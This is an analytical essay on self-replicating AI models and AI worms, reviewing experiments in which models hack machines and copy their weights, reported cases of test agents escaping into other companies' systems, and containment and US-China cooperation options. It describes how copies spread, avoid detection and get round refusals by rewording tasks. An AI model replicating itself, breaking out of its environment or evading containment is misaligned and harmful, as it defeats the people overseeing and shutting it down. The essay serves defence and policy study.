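Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that AI models could set up working copies of themselves on computers they already had access to. In a later study, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan tested 32 models, and 11 copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed", according to WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Copying is an obvious response to a prompt like that, so these results are better evidence that models can copy themselves than that they are inclined to.

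In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government. The tasks cover obtaining computing power, stealing a model's weights, starting a copy and keeping it running. The five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the steps. RepliBench scored each step separately, so a model could pass most of them and still be unable to carry out the whole process.

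In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues tested the whole sequence for the research group Palisade. They gave a model the name of a machine running a deliberately flawed website. The model had to find the flaw, get a login, copy a set of weights and a harness to the machine, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

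| Model in control | Model it copied | Working copies, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) |

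Claude and GPT had to install Qwen, a family of Chinese open-weight models, because they have no access to their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7 percent of all attempts.

In a separate run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help. The targets were easy, though. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers had set up every machine to point to the next target.

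Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The simulator has an unlimited supply of targets. Each simulated copy also seems to be as capable as Opus, although the copies in the experiment were Qwen models, which succeeded much less often.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm built at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. The worm used an open-weight model that runs on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI models need. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

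The network also included flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm exploited these flaws to take full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using public information the researchers had supplied.

Every machine on this network had a weakness the worm could use, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers wrote tools to do much of the copying because the model kept making mistakes. In the main runs, the copies shared a pool of GPUs and did not have to install the model themselves. The researchers tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts.

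In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic tested whether an AI could spread without data-centre chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a model with 9 billion weights got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes two more experiments. In one, a model with 26 billion weights ran slowly across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. In the other, researchers put an AI worm on one of eight cloud computers set up to resemble Android devices. With GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the full sequence.

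Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that the experiment was "engineered to succeed", since the researchers had told the models to spread and left the target machines open without a login. This test did skip the break-in, but the Palisade and Toronto tests included one, so that step is less speculative than he suggests.

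There is no publicly known case of an AI copying itself from network to network outside a test. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) says that AI agents have already broken out of their own systems and into others, but describes full escape as hypothetical. In July 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that the company had found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. OpenAI had disclosed days earlier that its models had hacked another company. These were real intrusions, but an agent that breaks into a system has not necessarily left a working copy of itself there. Anthropic had to search old records to find its models' break-ins, which suggests that people might not notice a real escape straight away.

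A person may be more likely than an AI to start such an outbreak. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said they worried more about criminals using AI agents than about an AI getting out of control by itself.

### Patching

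Conficker A and WannaCry each depended on one flaw in Windows, so a machine with the right patch was immune. But an AI can look for whatever weakness a machine has.

Suppose there are three possible weaknesses, and each machine independently has a 50 percent chance of having each one. A worm that uses only the first can infect half the machines, but it can't infect any once everyone has patched that weakness. An AI that can use all three can infect 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent, of the machines. Patching the first weakness everywhere lowers this to 75 percent, and patching the second as well lowers it to 50 percent.

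These numbers are invented and assume that the AI never fails. The Toronto worm failed in more than half of its attempts to take control, but its copies kept retrying difficult machines. A patch would also not fix some of the weaknesses they used. A default password, for example, stays dangerous until someone changes it.

Patching would still slow a self-spreading AI down. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists it among the measures that can still block the Toronto worm's paths, along with dividing up networks, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues also suggest using AI to find an organisation's weaknesses before an attacker does.

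For now, defenders would have more time than they did with WannaCry, which infected 7,000 computers in its first hour. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. Faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

### Blocking names and sinkholes

Defenders could calculate Conficker's domain names in advance and so block them. An AI that carries its own weights needs no orders from a controller, so it may never look up a domain name that a registry could block. If its copies exchanged information, they could choose their own contact points, including ordinary websites that nobody would want to take offline.

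The copies would still have to find one another. If two of them lost contact, they would have to pick the same meeting place independently. Copies of one model with the same instructions tend to make similar choices, so defenders who captured a copy could run it many times to see which places it picked. They would get a list of likely places rather than the exact location, because a model's answers vary and each copy will have seen different things. This is speculative, but it suggests that a self-spreading AI would be partly predictable.

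An AI could also respond to blocking much faster than Conficker's author, who took weeks to move from 250 names a day to 50,000. A copy that lost a contact point could try another without waiting for someone to write and distribute a new version. The tests offer some evidence of this kind of learning. Nolan reports that when small models in Anthropic's experiments left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent.

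Infected devices without a suitable GPU could not plan the Toronto worm's attacks themselves and had to query infected machines that had one. Network operators could block these connections, but the devices could switch to another infected GPU machine, so operators would have to find nearly all of those machines.

A sinkhole would also record nothing from an AI that never contacts a controller, so defenders would have to search for other signs. Network monitoring could have caught the Toronto worm because it reused stolen passwords and made regular connections through unusual channels. But a criminal would try to hide the worm, which the researchers deliberately did not do.

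### A kill switch in the code

WannaCry's kill switch was a simple rule in its code. An AI's harness is also ordinary code, so it could contain such a rule, perhaps by mistake. The model is harder to inspect because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of instructions. Even a kill switch in the harness might not last, because the Toronto worm could change its own source code after taking over a machine.

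Safety training can sometimes stop an AI from spreading, because a copy that refuses to attack makes no further copies. In Palisade's test of the third step in a chain, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs. But Palisade could often get around refusals by describing the task differently, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

Defenders might also be able to leave text on a machine that persuades the AI to stop or wastes its time. An AI has to read text from any machine it examines, and the worms that spread between AI agents show that text can redirect a model. An attacker would probably prepare for this defence, and the tests described above did not establish whether it would work.

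### Cleanup

Nolan reports that Anthropic expects an AI built on small models to double its number of infected devices every few days. If the number doubled every three days, defenders would have to remove 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21 percent, of the copies every day to keep the number constant. Conficker infections in a typical country fell by less than 1 percent a week.

The weights would be fairly easy to find on an infected machine because they take up many gigabytes. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that when an agent copies its weights as a file, the copy is perfect. Defenders could therefore search for an exact match, though they would also find legitimate downloads of the same model.

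Palisade's copies used different folders, start-up scripts and settings, so a removal tool that looked for fixed file names would miss some of them. Owners of infected machines would also have to replace any stolen passwords, which many of Shai-Hulud's victims were slow to do.

A country could clean up Conficker without waiting for others, but acting alone would work less well against an AI that could find new ways in. Even if the country removed every copy within its borders, one that survived abroad might return through a weakness nobody had patched. Cleanup would then depend on the least careful country, much as blocking Conficker B's domains depended on the least willing registry.

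### Chips, large files and data centres

An AI's size gives defenders an opportunity they did not have with earlier worms. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it in an hour requires an average of roughly 260 megabits per second. The new machine also needs powerful GPUs to run it. Air and colleagues think the shortage of poorly protected, internet-accessible GPU servers is probably the main obstacle to spread outside a laboratory.

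Many of these chips are in data centres, where an operator can disconnect a machine or cut its power. This is much easier than persuading millions of people to clean their home computers. Some of Palisade's copies downloaded their weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, without being told to. A site like that could refuse the download or give investigators a record of it, although the AI could still copy the weights from an infected machine.

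Operators would first have to recognise the AI among their customers. That could be hard, because large file transfers and busy GPUs are normal in a data centre, and Palisade's agents moved the weights in several different ways. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to figures cited by Air and colleagues.

This opportunity may also shrink as smaller models improve. Zhou and Freeman warn that an AI spread across household devices would have no central point to shut off. Running this way would make it slower and limit its numbers. If one copy needs 15 TV boxes, as in Anthropic's experiment, a million infected boxes could run only about 67,000 copies. But defenders would again have to rely on internet providers to contact customers, which did little to help clean up Conficker. The strongest models are too large for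 such devices, so data-centre operators would remain important against an AI that used one of those models.

### Emergency proposals

Vermeer (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, considers in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* what the United States could do about an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. Vermeer chose options that the US government might be able to carry out quickly and alone, but most turn out to need outside help.

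| Option | Whose help or consent it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse | None to launch, but other nuclear powers could mistake it for an attack | Buildings may shield the chips |
| Shutting down the root servers, the top level of the domain name system | 12 operators in the United States, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | An AI could use numerical addresses |
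| Making the largest networks withdraw the routes that carry internet traffic | Nearly all of those networks, most of them probably outside the United States | An AI might set up other routes |
| Disconnecting internet exchange points and undersea cables | Nearly every country | Private links and satellites would still work |
| Releasing a program that competes with the AI for computing power, or hunts and deletes it | Vermeer does not discuss consent | Such programs do not exist yet and could themselves get out of control |

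The root servers are the only part of the internet on this list that the United States could shut down with help from its allies alone, but shutting them down would do little to stop an AI. Other servers keep copies of the root information, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and the AI might not need lookups at all. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to coordinate the cleanup without the internet.

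The nuclear option is much more dangerous. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take about 150 detonations. A rival would have to believe, while its power grid was failing, that the United States was aiming at an AI. Washington would therefore need to convince its rivals of this beforehand, even if it needed no permission.

Vermeer considers the hunting program more promising, because it could use whole data centres while the AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But the program would have to enter and alter computers in other countries. When Sekoia and the FBI acted against PlugX, they took care not to do this without consent, even though they were using a simple command that they had tested. A government that found an American AI with hacking skills on its networks would have much more reason to object.

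Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on preventing a crisis and plan together before one happens. The paper leaves out more local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to particular data centres. A government could do this at home without asking a rival, but an AI that had already spread abroad could survive wherever another government did not do the same.

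*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers the earlier stages of an emergency. It found no agreed definition of a loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI once listed autonomous replication among the capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, but neither still did by May 2026.

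A government can adopt most of the measures that Somani and colleagues recommend without a rival's consent. It can protect employees who raise concerns, improve the security of model weights, and require AI companies to report incidents and rehearse their emergency plans. A shared definition and international warnings would require agreement. To track computing power, a government could count the chips in its own data centres but would need others to disclose theirs.

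RAND also ran an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the participants needed to establish who or what was behind the attack to shape the international response. The United States took seven months to make a formal accusation over WannaCry. With a spreading AI, it would be harder to establish who was responsible, since its makers might have released it deliberately, lost control of it or not known that somebody else was using their model.

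## Whether the record on worms predicts how rivals would treat a spreading AI

With no real outbreak of a spreading AI to study, we can only guess how rival governments would respond to one. The record on worms supports two opposite guesses. The hopeful one starts from Conficker:

1. In 2009, institutions in rival states acted together against the worm.
2. They did so because it was harming all of them, nobody knew who had made it, each could help by doing something cheap and reversible at home, and the request came from a technical body.
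3. A spreading AI would meet the same conditions.
4. So rivals would help to contain it.

The pessimistic guess, based on WannaCry, is that once people trace harmful code to a rival's laboratory or agency, they argue about where it came from, which makes cooperation much harder.

### Acting together or acting in parallel

China's registry blocked the .cn names that Conficker used, but saying that rival states acted together may be too strong. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, distinguish collaboration, in which parties pursue a goal jointly, from coordination, in which they pursue it independently and in parallel. China's part was mostly coordination, because it blocked names on its own systems and kept the infection data it collected.

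Stopping a spreading AI might not require joint emergency teams, which the record on worms gives little reason to expect. If every country removed the copies on its own machines, their engineers wouldn't need to work together. But every country would have to do this, because the AI could spread again from any that didn't.

### Why the rivals helped

Conficker met all four conditions at once, so it can't show by itself which of them mattered. Two later botnets help to separate them.

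| Condition | Conficker, 2009 | Nitol, 2012 | GameOver Zeus, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's own computers were infected | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Nobody had publicly named an author | Yes | Yes | No, the United States had charged a Russian |
| Helping was cheap and reversible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A technical body made the request | Yes, ICANN | No, Microsoft negotiated after seizing the domain | Partly, Washington asked ICANN to help |

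The only condition that all three cases clearly share is that the help was easy to give and to reverse. GameOver Zeus is the most useful of these cases because the United States wanted Russia both to block the botnet's domain names and to hand over Evgeniy Bogachev. The Russian registry blocked the names, which took little effort, but Russia did not hand over Bogachev. The comparison is imperfect because Russia doesn't extradite accused criminals and its intelligence services may have been using his botnet. But something similar happened in 2009, when China blocked domain names while the Conficker Working Group argued over whether to share infection data with China.

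The hopeful argument also leaves out the condition that Chinese engineers could check the Conficker request for themselves. This condition is easy to overlook because checking took so little effort in 2009, but it might be the hardest one to meet with an AI.

### Whether an AI would meet the conditions

The operator of a spreading AI could tell it to leave one country alone, and that country's government would then have less reason to help stop it. But the government couldn't count on the exemption lasting, especially if the AI's copies could rewrite their own instructions. An AI looking for powerful chips would also have good reason to enter both American and Chinese data centres.

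The AI's origin would be harder to keep out of the argument. Investigators who captured a copy could compare its weights with those of published models and probably soon identify the company that trained the original, but that wouldn't tell them who had released it. In the case of WannaCry, an agency reportedly built the exploit and other people used it, and governments argued for months without addressing each other's points. Still, people don't always blame the maker. Microsoft wrote the flawed software that let Conficker in, and it became one of the leaders of the defence.

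Helping to stop a spreading AI could cost much more than helping to stop Conficker did. Conficker B used about 31 .cn names a day. At the roughly 60 cents defenders paid for a name elsewhere, China's registry was giving up about $19 a day. Suppose an AI is hidden somewhere among 10,000 chips in a Chinese data centre, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. Switching them all off would cost $480,000 a day in lost rent, and the customers would lose their work as well. The chip figures are invented, but any realistic ones would also give a large gap.

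However, defenders may not need to switch off all 10,000 chips. If they can show that the AI is running on only 40 of them, disconnecting those would cost $1,920 a day. Better detection would therefore make the diplomacy easier too.

Finally, no technical body deals with all the companies that run AI chips the way ICANN dealt with the domain registries. But ICANN had to improvise its response to Conficker too. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* for direct channels where American and Chinese companies and researchers could share safety information. These would be closer to the contacts that worked in 2009 than a line between governments would be.

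### How far blame gets in the way

The argument from WannaCry is right that blame dominates public debate, but the case can't show that blame prevents containment, because the kill switch was already working when the accusations began.

GameOver Zeus is evidence against the pessimists' view, since the American charges did not stop the .ru block, but those charges named a private criminal rather than a government. No one in any of the cases from Conficker onwards publicly accused a government of releasing harmful code and then asked it to help contain that code.

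The nearest evidence comes from RAND's role-playing exercise about rogue AI agents, which it ran four times in 2025 with 50 players in all. The scenario began with an unexplained cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players thought that if China was responsible, the United States would have to prepare for Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but that if a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult.

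A week later in the game, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. All four groups then thought cooperation with China was vital, and wished the two countries had set up a private channel beforehand. This suggests that blaming an AI could bring rivals together, if they have not already spent a week preparing to fight each other. But the players were all advising an American president. Nobody played the Chinese government, which might have interpreted an American mobilisation very differently.

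The players also found measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting critical infrastructure. This is the best reply to the argument from WannaCry, because governments could start containing the AI while still arguing about its origin. But it assumes that governments would show some restraint. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* questions whether the United States would do so after an attack wrongly blamed on China, since that depends on a president who appoints capable intelligence officials and listens to them.

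In a milder but actual case in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed test systems and broke into the American company Hugging Face. The agents were not a worm, but it was soon publicly known that an American company had made them.

ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes a mixed reaction in China. State-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control and Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help. A science ministry newspaper gave a neutral, technical account. In late August, a state television commentary channel attacked the American company Anthropic and called for a scientific definition of AI safety that both sides could accept.

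The agents' origin clearly influenced the coverage, but it didn't stop the diplomacy. In September the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). However, the incident was an easy test, because the company the agents broke into was American and nobody needed Beijing to switch anything off.

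### An American model in Chinese data centres

Suppose an American company's model has escaped and is running in Chinese data centres, and Washington asks Beijing to shut them down. WannaCry is the closest precedent for the politics, because it carried an American exploit into Chinese networks. But the request would be new, because China would have to switch off machines it values and perhaps tell Washington which ones they were.

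Beijing would have several reasons for suspicion. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a request to switch chips off could look like an extension of that policy. Thorbecke writes that Beijing sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back. Chinese authorities also regard closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos as a security risk, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Those authorities might suspect that an American agency was controlling the AI.

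A suspicious government would first want its own way to find the copies. The American company could publish a fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file. Chinese operators could then search their own machines without revealing anything to Washington, much as Chinese engineers could check the Conficker domain names. The fingerprint would no longer match if the AI had compressed or altered its weights. Beijing would also want evidence that American data centres were shutting down their own copies.

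China would probably disconnect machines that were attacking Chinese networks, to protect itself. Whether it would also delete the model is much less certain. Unlike Conficker's domain names, which nobody in China had any use for, a leading American model could teach Chinese researchers a great deal. The record contains no example of a government destroying something so valuable because a rival asked.

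### A Chinese open-weight model with an unknown operator

If the spreading AI were a modified version of a Chinese open-weight model, and nobody knew who had modified it, the case would be much closer to Conficker. The worm's author used the published MD6 method, and nobody seriously held MD6's inventors responsible. The Chinese company would have contributed much more than one component, but anyone could have downloaded its model.

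Defenders would ask every country to isolate infected machines and download sites to watch for the AI fetching new copies of itself. They would also ask the Chinese developer to help predict the AI's behaviour, which its engineers might be able to do because they know how they trained the model. The developer could not simply send out a patch, as Microsoft did for Windows, because it doesn't control other people's copies.

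Washington would first want evidence that neither the developer nor the Chinese government was running the AI. Beijing would want to examine a captured copy to confirm that somebody had changed the model after its release. Comparing the copy's weights with those of the released model could confirm this, but it wouldn't identify who made the changes. Beijing would also want assurance that the United States would not use the outbreak as an excuse to ban Chinese models.

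Such a ban could hurt defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because the American models it tried first would not process the attack data. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) uses this to argue against judging models good or bad by their country of origin. He somewhat overstates the model's role, since ChinaTalk found that Hugging Face mostly used it to investigate the attack afterwards. But his point about access still holds, because the company could use a Chinese model in an emergency without asking either government.

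The hopeful argument is strongest here because both governments would have infected machines, neither would have an obvious reason to protect the operator, and each could do much of the work within its own borders. Their response would go better if they had practised. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that national teams for open-weight AI incidents exchange intelligence across borders and hold joint drills, though it puts building domestic capabilities first.

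### A system that its host government profits from

Third, a government might shelter the AI because it brings in money or intelligence. Air and colleagues think state-aligned hackers have good reasons to use AI worms, including evading sanctions and keeping access to networks that defenders are trying to clean. The closest precedent is Bogachev and his botnet.

Other countries would be asking the host to give up something useful. The host would first want to know what it would get in return, or see evidence that the AI threatened its own networks. Appeals to the common good probably wouldn't achieve much.

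The host state might still agree to a smaller step, as Russia did with the .ru names. It might stop the AI from attacking certain countries while letting it run at home. That would be less reassuring than a similar step against a botnet, because one surviving copy of the AI could restart the outbreak.

If the host were North Korea, China would have some influence over it, but there is no public sign that China used that influence after WannaCry.

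Foreign governments would also want proof that the host was sheltering the AI, and they might not get it before somebody acted. Just Security describes a US memo that allows private companies to conduct cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. Under the memo, a group is a legitimate target unless American intelligence agencies show that it is connected to a foreign government. An American company could therefore attack the AI while its connection to the host was still unclear, and the host might see this as an attack by the United States.

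### What people have argued in print

Nobody seems to have published an argument that uses Conficker to predict how rivals would treat a spreading AI. Writers on AI mention worms for other purposes. The essay *You can't just unplug superintelligence* lists Conficker and WannaCry among programs that spread beyond anyone's control, and concludes that an advanced AI would be just as hard to contain. The essay makes containment sound more hopeless than it was, since WannaCry had a kill switch. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses WannaCry as a precedent for economic damage.

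*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) comes closer. It argues that governments should treat very large cyberattacks on states as disasters, with a designated coordinating authority and shared evidence, and recommends similar arrangements for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But it is about companies and investigators who failed to coordinate, not governments that distrust each other.

Most arguments for cooperation between rivals rest on their general shared interests. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China both now take the most extreme AI risks seriously, and should start by discussing how to test models for them. Chinese experts quoted in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) say that cooperation is vital because the risks cross borders. These arguments show that both sides would benefit from cooperating,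 but both would also have benefited from cleaning up Conficker, and millions of machines stayed infected.

Bucknall and colleagues are more specific about when rivals cooperate, though none of their examples involves worms. In the early 1960s, for instance, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so because the devices made both countries safer and the designs revealed little else. The paper suggests that states might share, on similar terms, methods for stopping an AI from replicating itself.

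It also identifies four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety. The work might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets or give somebody a chance to cause harm. The paper is about research, but the last three dangers also apply to an emergency:

| Emergency measure | Could help the rival's AI | Could reveal secrets | Could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
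| Publishing a fingerprint of the weights | No | Very little | Very little |
| Sharing a captured copy | Yes, if the model is better than the rival's own | Possibly | Yes, a recipient could release it again |
| Sharing a list of infected machines | No | Yes | Yes, it is also a list of targets |
| Running a joint removal program | Possibly | Yes | Yes, it could contain a back door |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check what another party claims about its AI) are among the easier areas for cooperation. Western and Chinese academics who met in Venice also picked out verification. This is encouraging because a government that received a shutdown request would need that kind of check.

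Official talks have moved more slowly. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic, according to participants quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed on new talks, and in September they promised another exchange by November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that on 17 November the exchange was still due and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

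Some of the American enthusiasm for talks could give Chinese officials a good reason to say very little in them. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who said the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

Two proposals for regular contact between the U.S. and China use military precedents. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, starts from the Cold War hotline but admits that China has ignored such lines during crises, including the spy balloon incident of 2023. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, prefer to follow the two countries' talks on military safety at sea, which they think lasted because they were regular and narrow in subject. The Chinese registry's quick reply about Conficker suggests that engineers may sometimes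 respond when political leaders would not.

Some sceptics doubt that talks on AI would achieve much, while others fear the limits they might produce. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) considers international coordination on AI "close to impossible" for now and advises states to prepare for what they could agree after a crisis. It adds that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than create new ones. The response to Conficker partly supports this, since the defenders improvised a great deal but relied on ICANN's existing contacts and contracts. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports channels for managing crises but warns against enforceable limits on AI, which it thinks would let other countries catch up. An agreement to shut down a spreading AI would have to be narrow to satisfy such critics.

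### How little the record can show

Conficker, Nitol and GameOver Zeus are three cases in which defenders needed a block from an organisation in China or Russia and got it. Three cases are too few to show that rivals usually agree. If rivals refused 63 percent of such requests, the chance of three agreements in a row would still be 0.37³, or about 5 percent. So the record doesn't rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that rivals refuse more often than they agree.

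The cases are also famous partly because they went well. A registry that ignores an emailed request rarely makes the news. Nobody knows the real proportions, but suppose rivals agree to half of all requests, and the public hears about 90 percent of the agreements and only 10 percent of the refusals. Then 90 percent of the known cases would be agreements.

Even rivals willing to cooperate might be too slow. Bringing in the domain registries for Conficker C took about three weeks. An AI that doubled its copies every three days would multiply 128-fold in that time. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington in which the players did shut down a rogue AI internationally. They needed a few months, and by then a more capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

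The biggest gap in this record is that none of these cases required a state to shut down something it valued. The Chinese and Russian registries gave up a few fees, and Peng Yong got his domain back. Arms control is a better guide to how states act when they have more to lose. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed valuable missiles at each other's request, but only after years of negotiation and with inspectors on site. No public agreement lets American and Chinese inspectors into each other's data centres.
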